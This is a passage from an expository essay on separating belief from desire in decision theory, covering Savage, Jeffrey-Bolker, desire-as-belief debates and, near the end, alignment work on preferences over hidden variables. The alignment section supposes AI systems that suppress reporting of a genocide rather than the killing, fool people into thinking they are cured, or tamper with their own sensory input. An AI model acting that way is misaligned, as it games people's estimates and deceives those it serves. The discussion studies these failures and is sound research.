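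Baccelli argues that a complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices, at least for people who can't influence the event. No bet can reveal what the downhearted husband believes. Even when tastes visibly change with the state, choices may be too disorganised to reveal beliefs. Baccelli imagines an agent whose utility for $x is x, −x, √x and −√x in four states. He knows of no theorem that could derive her beliefs from her choices, and conjectures that none is possible.

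Economists often require that every statement about preference be a statement about choice. Baccelli concludes that they must either relax this requirement or give up on identifying beliefs. Giving up on beliefs would be hard, Baccelli argues, because many results in economics depend on what people believe or on the assumption that people start with the same beliefs.

Tsakas's method asks for no preferences beyond ordinary choices, but those choices fix a belief only in combination with assumptions that no choice can test, such as Ana's indifference to sandstone. So despite this apparent counterexample, Baccelli is right that choices alone aren't enough. He is wrong, though, if he means that only impossible choices could supply the missing evidence. Background knowledge, such as what we know about sandstone or about the school in the third village, can supply it too. For most practical purposes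 this knowledge seems the better option, since other people can check it and the agent doesn't have to answer strange questions.

### From representation theorems to minds

Philosophers have raised a broader objection to inferring minds from theorems like Savage's. The American philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that an agent who satisfies the axioms needn't have probabilities for beliefs at all. Take Ana's probability P for each event and define a new degree of belief

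$$b(E)=9\,P(E)+1$$

Her degree of belief b runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. Her belief in A is 6.4 and her belief in B is 4.6. These add up to 11, while her belief that one or the other is true is 10, so b isn't a probability, even when multiplied by a constant. But if she decides by subtracting 1 from each b, dividing by 9 and using the results to weight her utilities, she will make the same choices.

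Bea disagrees with Ana about which village is more likely to have the water. In Zynda's alternative, an agent with b as her degrees of belief agrees with Ana about this but uses a different decision rule. Savage's uniqueness result doesn't exclude this agent because it concerns only representations in which the agent maximises expected utility.

One could reply that b is just another scale, as Fahrenheit is for temperature. That seems right if the numbers have no role except in choices. If 6.4 on one scale leads to exactly the same behaviour as 0.6 on the other, it is hard to see how the two beliefs would differ. But if b is just another scale, the theorem shows only that we can describe rational people's beliefs on a scale where they add up like probabilities, not that their beliefs must add up that way.

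Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can neither tell us what degrees of belief are nor justify the rules of expected utility theory. Real people violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. And if we define a person's beliefs as whatever probabilities represent her choices, those beliefs may not explain what we ordinarily use beliefs to explain. For example, Savage's method describes the devastated husband as certain that his wife will live. If he lies awake all night before the operation, that description leaves his fear unexplained, while a belief that she has an even chance of dying would explain both his fear and his bets.

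Edward Elliott is more optimistic about what theorems can do. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, he proved a result for people whose beliefs may be incoherent and who maximise expected utility only over a limited class of gambles. This partly answers the objection that real people violate the axioms. It doesn't help us choose between descriptions that fit the same preferences, because weakening the requirements on people's choices can't make those choices more informative. To find out whether the husband is certain or afraid, we would still do better to ask him or check whether he has been sleeping.

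## Beliefs and desires over the same propositions

In Savage's theory, "water lies under A" has a probability but no utility. Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, beliefs and desires are both about propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. The proposition that Ana's well works is the set of all worlds in which it works. Ana gives it a probability, which measures how confident she is that it is true, and a desirability, which measures how much she would welcome the news that it is true. She can therefore want an unobserved fact to hold without anyone describing it as the outcome of an act.

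### Desirability as an average

Most propositions can be true in better and worse ways. Jeffrey takes the desirability V of a proposition A to be the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true:

$$V(A)=\sum_i P(A_i\mid A)\,V(A_i)$$

The Aᵢ are any set of propositions that exclude one another and together cover every way for A to be true.

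Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies this to the "refreshing swim with friends" that Savage had treated as an outcome. A swimmer might get cramp and might then drown. Suppose a swim without cramp is worth 10, cramp that she survives is worth 2, and drowning is worth −1,000. If she thinks one in ten swimmers with cramp drowns, cramp is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −98.2. If she gives cramp a probability of 0.01, the swim is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 98.2, or about 8.9. Now she reads that the currents are strong and that half of those who get cramp drown. The value of the swim falls to about 4.9, although drowning is still worth −1,000 to her.

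Broome argues that a preference about anything depends on beliefs, because nobody is certain what it will lead to. He allows that complete possible worlds might be an exception. Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, ruled out this exception by assuming that every proposition divides into more specific ones. Savage's u is supposed to measure taste alone, but Jeffrey's V mixes taste with belief however finely we describe what the agent wants.

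### Wanting a fact that one will never learn

A fact can be desirable even if we never learn it, though Jeffrey's talk of welcome news may suggest otherwise. The formula averages over all the worlds in which the well works, including those in which nobody tells Ana. "The well works" and "Ana learns that the well works" are different propositions, and she can want one much more than the other.

But a high desirability doesn't prove that she wants the fact for its own sake. A donor who only wants a thank-you letter also finds a working well more desirable than a broken one, as long as she expects a working well to lead to a letter.

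Jeffrey's theory lets Ana directly rank the two propositions that matter here, "the well works and she thinks it failed" and "the well failed and she thinks it failed". She can't choose between them, because she can make only propositions about her own actions true. Her ranking must therefore be a judgement rather than a disposition to choose.

### Bolker's objection

Bolker objected to the impossible acts in Savage's theory because he thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they believe cannot happen. Broome gives the example of a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. The coin doesn't affect the weather, so to rank this gamble Ana has to imagine a world where cause and effect work differently from how she believes they do.

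Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not". She can consider "the coin lands heads and tomorrow is fine", and give it whatever probability she thinks it has. She can also consider "tomorrow is fine or there is a storm", where fine weather and storms keep the relative probabilities she actually gives them. She doesn't have to evaluate a gamble in which a coin decides between them. The theory also leaves out any proposition she gives zero probability. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that it avoids impossible gambles.

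Acts also aren't events in Savage's framework, so Ana has no probability for "I will fund a well in A". In Jeffrey's framework, this is a proposition like any other, so she can assign it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes assigning probabilities to one's own acts as slightly uncomfortable, because it is as if Ana viewed her own options from the outside.

In Ana's original choice, the two theories agree. The desirability of funding A is the probability of water under A, given that she funds A, multiplied by 1. Funding A is not evidence about the groundwater, so the probability is still 0.6. The theories disagree when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. Broome's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other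 gets nothing. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that your twin will do whatever you do. The desirability of acting nicely is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the desirability of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily.

Most people think that you should therefore be nasty and that Jeffrey's theory gives bad advice here. Broome accepts that this may be a serious weakness in a theory of decision, but not in a theory of valuation. If you learned that you were going to act nicely, you would have good reason to be pleased, since your twin would probably do the same. This defence works well for Ana because we are asking which facts she would welcome, and we can answer that without settling what people should do when their acts are evidence.

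### Bolker's theorem

In the 1960s, Bolker proved that preferences among propositions can yield probabilities and desirabilities. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy two further axioms.

The averaging axiom applies to propositions A and B that can't both be true. If Ana prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she must rank "A or B" equally with both. This axiom is weaker than Savage's P2, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it doesn't directly conflict with the choices Allais described.

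The impartiality axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose that A and B both have a desirability of 0, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and that a third proposition C has a desirability of 6 and a probability of 0.1. No two of them can be true together. Then

$$V(A\text{ or }C)=\frac{0.1\times 6}{0.2+0.1}=2,\qquad V(B\text{ or }C)=\frac{0.1\times 6}{0.5+0.1}=1$$

Ana prefers "A or C" because A is less probable than B, so C has more weight in "A or C" than in "B or C". If A and B were equally probable, she would be indifferent. The axiom requires this test of equal probability to give the same result whichever third proposition we use, as long as its desirability differs from that of A and B. It plays the role that P4 plays in Savage's theory. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome thinks P4 is no better justified, since explaining why it is plausible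 also requires assuming some expected utility theory.

If the ranking satisfies these conditions, there are a probability P and a signed measure ν such that Ana prefers A to B exactly when ν(A)/P(A) is greater than ν(B)/P(B). A signed measure is a function that may take negative values and that adds up over propositions that exclude one another, as probabilities do. The desirability of a proposition is the ratio

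$$V(A)=\frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)}$$

Broome advises thinking of ν as the product of probability and desirability. The averaging formula then follows, because the desirability of "A or B" is ν(A) plus ν(B), divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

Other theorists have since connected the two theories. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) derives Savage's theory within a framework built on Jeffrey's, under special assumptions about the objects of choice. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) use states that already describe what the agent gets, and can derive the outcomes from the agent's ranking of events. Some of their axioms resemble Savage's and others resemble Bolker's.

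### How belief and desire mix

Bolker also proved that the ranking leaves both functions partly open. Choose numbers a, b, c and d, and replace P and V with

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\bigl(c\,V(A)+d\bigr),\qquad V'(A)=\frac{a\,V(A)+b}{c\,V(A)+d}$$

The new pair represents the same preferences if three conditions hold. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V rises. Second, cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, cV(T) + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Here T is a proposition that is necessarily true, such as "it will rain or it won't".

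Suppose a farmer thinks rain and no rain equally probable and gives them desirabilities of 2 and 0. The desirability of T is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The values a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 0.75 satisfy all three conditions for these propositions.

| | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 | 2/1.25 = 1.6 |
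| No rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0/0.75 = 0 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 × 1.6 = 1 |

The ranking hasn't changed, and the new desirability of T is still the average of the other two. The averaging also holds for all other propositions, because P′V′ equals aPV + bP, and both PV and P add up over mutually exclusive propositions. The same preferences therefore fit both a farmer who is undecided about the weather and very keen on rain, and one who is fairly optimistic and somewhat less keen.

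The two descriptions can even differ on which event is more probable. If the farmer had started with a 0.45 probability of rain, the desirability of T would have been 0.9. With c still at 0.25, d would have to be 0.775, and the probability of rain would become 0.45 × 1.275, or about 0.57.

This resembles the rescaling that made Mr Smith's beliefs hard to measure, but it is more limited. That rescaling allowed any positive factor for each state, whereas the factor here, cV(A) + d, depends only on how desirable the proposition is, so equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. If a proposition is exactly as desirable as T, its factor is 1 and its probability can't change. For example, the farmer doesn't care how a coin lands, so "heads" is exactly as desirable as T, and his preferences determine its probability uniquely. Such propositions are similar to Ramsey's ethically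 neutral ones. The farmer's preferences leave probabilities undetermined only for facts he would be glad or sorry to learn, and those are the facts about which an observer most wants to separate belief from desire.

### What would make the probability unique

The second condition limits how much the probabilities can change. With c at 0.25 and d at 0.75, the factor is negative for any proposition with a desirability below −3. If the farmer gives drought a desirability of −8, an observer can't use these values of c and d, and so can't assign rain a probability of 0.625. Suppose his desirabilities run from −8 to 10, with rain still at 2 and T at 1. Then c must lie between −1/9 and 1/9, and the probability of rain between about 0.44 and 0.56. If his desirabilities run from −999 to 1,001, the probability of rain must lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

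If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0. The probability is then unique, and the desirability is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A limit on even one side removes this uniqueness because, as Broome notes, we can then always transform the desirabilities into ones with limits on both sides.

Savage's theory doesn't allow unlimited utilities. If prizes had utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, a gamble could give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on forever. Each prize would add 1 to the expected utility, which would therefore be infinite. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because the agent can't attach whatever probabilities she likes to the prizes. But it is hard to tell from someone's preferences whether desirability is unlimited for her. It isn't enough that she ranks no proposition best and none worst. Jeffrey stated a necessary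 and sufficient condition, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque".

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a different remedy in 1999. He thinks Jeffrey's theory should leave the probability open, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs. If we want a unique probability, we can add the person's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, together with axioms for those judgements. If the farmer's preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, one such judgement can be enough. Suppose he judges rain and no rain equally likely. Then they must have equal factors, and since one is more desirable than the other, c must be 0, which fixes all his other probabilities too.

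Joyce's judgements of likelihood are much like those DeGroot started from, and economists who accept only choices as evidence will distrust them for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the lack of a unique probability in Jeffrey's theory may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored it. It also reports a result by Richard Bradley that needs no separate judgements of likelihood. If the agent ranks indicative conditionals (sentences like "if it rained last night, the road is wet") as well as ordinary propositions, and her preferences satisfy some extra axioms for these conditionals, they again determine a unique probability.

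### Preferences as two probabilities

Wei Dai's post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports Vladimir Nesov's remark that if a probability and a utility can represent a set of preferences, so can two probabilities.

We can choose the zero and unit of desirability so that no proposition has a negative value and T has a value of 1. The product of probability and desirability, Q = PV, is then never negative and adds up to 1, so it is also a probability. Each proposition's desirability is the ratio Q/P. In the farmer's case, Q is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for rain and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for no rain. We can read Q as each proposition's share of the total expected value. Bolker's transformation mixes some of this desire into the belief, since the new probability of rain in the table is three quarters of P plus one quarter of Q, or 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

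New evidence doesn't help us to tell P and Q apart. If the farmer learns that E is true, he should rank each proposition A by the desirability of "A and E", which is

$$\frac{Q(A\text{ and }E)}{P(A\text{ and }E)}=\frac{Q(E)}{P(E)}\cdot\frac{Q(A\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}$$

The first factor is the same for every A, so he gets the right ranking by updating both P and Q by Bayes' rule, as he should update beliefs.

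Wei Dai asks why, in that case, people divide their preferences into beliefs and values as they do, and think that beliefs can be right or wrong to a greater degree than values. A comment under the post proposes two reasons. An agent with one probability and one utility does only half as much updating. And if people start with similar beliefs and differ in their values instead, they can share their conclusions without explaining all their evidence.

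The second reason seems more important. A neighbour who wants dry weather for her hay can use the farmer's estimate that rain has a probability of 0.5, but not the 0.625, which partly reflects his hopes. Someone whose beliefs were Q would also be certain of rain and astonished by a dry morning. P and Q differ in how they affect what the farmer tells people and what surprises him, even though we can exchange some of one for the other without changing his preferences.

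### Whether a desire could be a belief

If beliefs and desires are about the same propositions, a desire may be a special kind of belief. Ana's desire for the well to work might be her belief that it would be good if it did. David Hume denied that beliefs and desires are necessarily connected, even in a perfectly rational person. According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs tell us how to get what we want, but we never act without a desire. An opponent of this theory can point to someone who has no wish to give away her money and does so only because she believes it would be good.

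David Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, which first appeared in 1988 and came out again online in 2009, defended Hume against one such opponent. Let W be the proposition that the well works, and G the proposition that it is good for it to work. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that

$$V(W)=P(G)$$

and that for every other proposition there is likewise a proposition about its goodness. We have to measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 for this to make sense. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, notice a complication that comes from Bolker's transformations. If the equation holds for one probability and desirability that fit Ana's preferences, it will fail for others that fit them equally well. They take the thesis to require only that it hold for some suitable pair.

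Lewis's strategy was to let the agent learn something and show that the two sides of the equation come apart. In Hájek and Pettit's outline of his 1988 proof, P(G) changes as a linear function of the new evidence, while V(W) changes as one linear function divided by another. We can see the difference by giving Ana four possibilities:

- W and G are both true, with probability x.
- W is true and G is false, with probability (1 − x)/3.
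- W is false and G is true, with probability (1 − x)/3.
- W and G are both false, with probability (1 − x)/3.

Suppose that a working well is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$P(G)=x+\frac{1-x}{3}=\frac{1+2x}{3},\qquad V(W)=\frac{x}{x+\frac{1-x}{3}}=\frac{3x}{1+2x}$$

If x is 1/4, both equal 0.5, as the thesis requires. Now Ana gets evidence that raises x to 0.4 and leaves the other three possibilities equally probable. (Jeffrey had worked out this kind of learning, in which evidence makes something more probable without making it certain.) Her belief that the well would be good rises to 0.6, but her desire for it to work rises to about 0.67. In this example, the two are equal only when x is 1/4 or 1.

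Lewis later gave a simpler argument, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate in a few steps.

1. V(W) = P(G), both before and after Ana learns anything.
2. Learning that W is true doesn't change how desirable W is.
3. After she learns W, her probability for G is P(G | W), so by the first step the desirability of W is then P(G | W).
4. By the second step, this is the same as it was before, so P(G | W) = P(G).
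5. But she could learn something that makes this false.

The last step starts again with four equally probable possibilities, and a reliable source tells Ana only that W and G aren't both true. Three possibilities remain, each with probability 1/3. P(G) is now 1/3, but P(G | W) is 0, because W rules out G. To keep the thesis true, she would have to refuse to learn from some evidence. Hájek and Pettit point out that replacing the exact equation with near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the gap between the two sides can be large.

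### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that Lewis refuted a thesis that nobody needed to hold. A rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be, which differs from how confident she is that they are good. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent confident that a new village bench would do good worth 1, and 50 per cent confident that a vaccine would do good worth 100. Otherwise each would do none. By Lewis's equation she should want the bench more, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5. But the expected goodness of the bench is 0.9 and that of the vaccine is 50, and she would surely prefer the vaccine.

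Broome's version is consistent with decision theory, as the four possibilities show. The expected goodness of W, supposing W is true, is 1 × P(G | W) + 0 × P(not-G | W). At x = 0.4 this is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which matches V(W). It matches for every other x too, because Jeffrey uses the same conditional average. Broome thinks that followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept this principle. If so, it can't settle whether beliefs about goodness produce desires or merely accompany them.

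### A changing meaning of "good"

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but point out that they assume G is the same proposition for everyone, whatever they believe. Suppose instead that "it is good that the well works" means "I approve of the well working", as some subjectivists hold. The sentence then expresses a different proposition for each speaker, and perhaps for the same speaker after she changes her mind. When Ana's desire rises to 0.67, the sentence may come to express a proposition with that probability, in which case the equation still holds.

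Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". If we can pick a new proposition whenever the old one fails, we can nearly always find one with the right probability, but it may have nothing to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious moral theories give independent reasons for choosing the proposition. For example, some consequentialists think the right act is the one that does the most good by the agent's own estimate. On this view, what "right" means for Ana depends on her probabilities, so it changes as she learns.

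An obvious objection is that people could no longer disagree. If Ana calls the well good and Bea denies it, each is only reporting her own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, so they will still have something to discuss.

That may preserve disagreement, but in a case like Ana's, the subjectivist version matches her desire to a belief about her own approval, whereas the opponent of Hume wanted a belief about the well to be able to motivate her. The consequentialist version comes closer to that, because a belief about which act would do the most expected good is at least partly about the village.

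### Facts and values

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what Ana can learn. They describe each possible world as a pair: the facts and the truths about what is good. The probability of a world is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its values, so evidence about the facts doesn't change Ana's probabilities for the values. Suppose she gives W a probability of 0.6 and G a probability of 0.9. If a surveyor's report lowers the probability of W to 0.3, G stays at 0.9, and so does her desire for the well to work. The thesis and Lewis's second step can then both hold. Learning that W and G aren't both true could make them conflict, but the restriction excludes this news because it isn't about the facts alone.

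Facts do seem to bear on whether a working well is good, since the water might contain arsenic. Bradley and List therefore think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete descriptions of the facts. Suppose arsenic is the only other fact that matters, and Ana thinks a working well has a 0.8 chance of giving clean water. She is 95 per cent confident that a clean well is good and 10 per cent confident that a poisoned one is. Her desire for the well to work is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. Desire for an ordinary proposition is thus an average of beliefs about goodness, much like Broome's expected goodness.

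Bradley and List say that Lewis's second step loses its appeal if evidence about the facts changes her views about values. They imagine an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, and who prefers athletic excellence to depend mostly on jumping. If he learned he would run well, he might prefer it to depend mostly on running. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible. One can consistently hold any two of these claims but not all three: that desire always matches belief in goodness, that learning a proposition never changes how much one desires it, and that facts and values are sometimes correlated.

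Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), go further, arguing that Lewis's second step contradicts the standard form of the decision theory he was using. One way to see a conflict is to set the desirability of T at 0, as Broome does for convenience. Once Ana is certain that the well works, W is as certain as T, so its desirability must also be 0. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome some news would be, since she gains nothing by hearing what she already knows. It makes less sense if desirability measures how good she thinks it is that the village has water, because she still values the water after it arrives. Lewis's step is false on the first reading and plausible on the second. But the simple equation still fails on the first reading, because her belief that the well is good can stay at 0.9 while the value of the news falls to 0.

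In the most defensible version of desire-as-belief, therefore, a desire is an average of beliefs about what is good. This may well be true of some people, but even their desire for a fact would not be the belief that the fact obtains. Ana could be 60 per cent confident that her well works and want it to work to degree 0.78. A report could then lower her confidence to 30 per cent without changing how much she wants the well to work.

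## Preferences about hidden variables in the agent's model

If Ana wants the water in her well to be safe, her preference is about a latent variable, a quantity in her model of the world that she infers but never observes directly. No photograph of the well would show whether the water contains arsenic. Most things people care about are latent in this sense. Nobody observes another person's happiness directly, and we infer even a tree from the light that reaches our eyes.

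Let X be what Ana observes and Z the hidden variable. For each act a, her model gives a joint probability P(x, z | a), which is how likely she thinks it is that X will be x and Z will be z if she performs a. If her utility depends only on Z, the expected utility of the act is

$$U(a)=\sum_{x,z}P(x,z\mid a)\,u(z)=\sum_z P(z\mid a)\,u(z)$$

The observations drop out of the sum. Suppose Ana can pay for a shallow or a deep borehole, and the charity will send her a photograph of the water. She thinks the water has a 0.9 chance of looking clear at either depth, and that its appearance is unrelated to whether it contains arsenic.

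| | Clear and safe | Clear with arsenic | Cloudy and safe | Cloudy with arsenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow borehole | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Deep borehole | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

If safe water has a utility of 1 and unsafe water 0, the shallow borehole has an expected utility of 0.6 and the deep one 0.95. Someone who cared only about the photograph would be indifferent between the two, and would choose the shallow one if it cost a dollar less.

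Paying extra for the deep borehole therefore shows that Ana cares about more than what she will see. To show that she also cares about more than what she will believe, we would need a choice like the one between the two drilling firms.

She also can't learn from the photographs whether she is wrong about arsenic, because someone who thought deep water was usually poisoned would predict the same photographs just as well. So two people can agree about everything they will ever observe, both want safe water, and still choose different boreholes.

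### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI system would have to do to satisfy such preferences on a person's behalf. He works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want.

"The Pointers Problem" starts from two claims that are hard to combine. People value the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it. But what they value can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They value things like trees and other people's happiness, which are variables in their own models. The problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, those variables correspond to, if any.

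Suppose an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Nothing in the pictures draws her attention to it, so she ranks that world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. The pictures from a few other worlds include a news broadcast showing mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

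Suppose she scores each world by her confidence that it contains no genocide. Suppose also that she thinks 5 per cent of the worlds contain one, and that the pictures would reveal it half the time. If she sees no graves, her confidence should be 0.95/0.975, or about 97 per cent. Every world without graves in its pictures gets this score, including those with a hidden genocide. A system that tries to bring about a world with the highest score can therefore prevent either the killing or the reporting, and it has no reason to prevent the killing if preventing the reporting is easier.

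Her scores would be reasonable for worlds picked at random. They become unreliable when a system selects worlds with high scores, because it may pick worlds where the evidence is misleading. She has the right preference throughout, but her rankings are based on her estimates of Z, so the system optimizes for those estimates rather than for Z itself.

One remedy is to describe the system's possible actions to her and ask her to rank those instead. Wentworth thinks this could work for a person with an accurate model of the world, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of where each action fitted into her model. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their models at all. A premodern thinker asked to rank two programmes of genetic engineering, for example, would have no variables to describe them with.

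Watching what Ana does wouldn't reveal all her values either. She may value the happiness of people she has never heard of. To choose well, she only has to know how her utility changes with the things her choice affects. If none of her options affects those people, their happiness adds the same amount to the utility of every option, so she doesn't need to think about them, and her choices can't reveal how much she values their happiness.

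The helper therefore has to choose between the person's model, which may give wrong predictions, and a better one, which may not contain the variables she cares about.

### Variables that the helper does not share

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) illustrates the mismatch with depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes a group of symptoms. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no separate condition behind them.

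The two models can fit the same correlations and still lead to different treatment choices. If a hidden condition causes both insomnia and low mood, a sleeping pill treats one symptom but not the condition. If insomnia and low mood worsen each other, the pill may relieve both.

Demski imagines that people can only think about depression in the first way and want to get rid of it. An AI system has the second model, which is more accurate but has no variable called "depression". The system shouldn't just convince people that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it relied on their model instead. As Demski describes it, Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should not act on the least bad one.

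He proposes starting from the beliefs of the person who wants help. She may come to think that the system tracks her depression better than she does, just as she might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. The system should use models that, by her own standards, track what she cares about. Its estimates have to correlate with the true value of the variable as she understands it, because if they only had to match her own estimate, the system could succeed by fooling her.

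This is a sensible standard, and roughly how people already choose doctors. But she never observes the variable, so she can't check the correlation directly and has to judge it from the psychiatrist's training and results. The proposal therefore replaces her beliefs about depression with her beliefs about who understands it. It also works only while she still believes there is a variable to track.

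### The believer in ghosts

Wentworth uses the happiness of ghosts as an example of a variable that corresponds to nothing in the world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just want to believe that they are. What should a helper do for this person if there are no ghosts?

One answer is that there is nothing to do, since no ghost is unhappy. Demski therefore makes the belief more important. You and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you explain to yourselves in terms of ghosts why you should be honest, work hard and not murder your relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. He lists three possible reactions:

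- You drop the explanations and keep your other values as intact as possible, so you still think lying is bad.
- You drop every value that you used to explain by ghosts. You still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer care much about truth, family or hard work.
- You keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by working out which ones you would have come to hold anyway.

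Your old preferences may not determine which reaction is right. Let your utility be hH + gG, where H is 1 if you are honest and G is 1 if the ghosts are happy. Suppose you were certain that the ghosts are happy exactly when you are honest. Honesty was then worth h + g to you, say 10, and your choices could not show how much of that came from h and how much from g. Once the ghosts are gone, honesty is worth only h. The three reactions correspond to setting h to 10, to 0, and to a value in between.

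The problem would be smaller if you had always had some doubts. With h = 4, g = 6 and 90 per cent confidence in ghosts, honesty would have been worth 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4. Learning that there are no ghosts would reduce this to 4 without changing your tastes. Demski accepts that a helper who could infer how you would update would have no difficulty with this case. His harder case is a believer who would react in a particular way but doesn't trust that reaction in advance. She wouldn't want a helper to treat her first response as her true values, and he thinks she would need philosophical help to decide how to respond.

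Working out what she would have valued anyway is the most attractive of the three reactions, but she can't do it by consulting a utility function she already has. She has to decide what she thinks of honesty now.

### Carrying a utility function over to a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looks for a mechanical procedure to adapt an agent's utility function, defined over the hidden states of one model, when the agent adopts a better model with different states. The agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent's builders want it to change the world, and an agent that values its input might tamper with it.

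Both of his models have finitely many hidden states. After each action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the state determines the probability of each observation. He looks for a function φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{r}\varphi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

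Here r runs over the old states. To find φ, he also uses a function ψ that translates old states into new ones, and tries to satisfy

$$T_1^{a}\approx \psi\,T_0^{a}\,\varphi,\qquad A_1\approx A_0\,\varphi$$

T is the table of probabilities for moving between states after action a, A is the table of probabilities for observations, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The agent should be able to predict what an action will do in the new model by translating into the old one, predicting there and translating back. It should also expect similar observations under both models. De Blanc adds the same requirements in the opposite direction and uses a program to search for the φ and ψ with the smallest total error.

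He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five places. The last column of the table applies his result to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

| Place in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
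|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The last column is a better test of a preference about something hidden, because the second place looks the same as its neighbour in the middle. In that column, the method gives the middle place half the value of the second place. This is a reasonable compromise, but the original goal didn't require it.

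De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It also has to match every new state to one or more old states, because the probabilities in φ must add up to 1 for each new state. If all of the ghost believer's old states contained ghosts, the method would translate a world without ghosts into a mixture of states with happy and unhappy ghosts. It can't indicate that the old variable has no counterpart, which Demski wanted a translation to be able to do.

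### When a translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a variable from her own. The two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between the observables, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value.

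They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if the value of hers can also be determined from each observable alone. They call such a variable a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate parts of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature from either part, and once we know it, the detailed state of one part adds almost no information about the other.

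The "if" half holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two observables, so it must contain any information that both carry. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice can recover her variable in both cases only if each observable alone determines it. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem.

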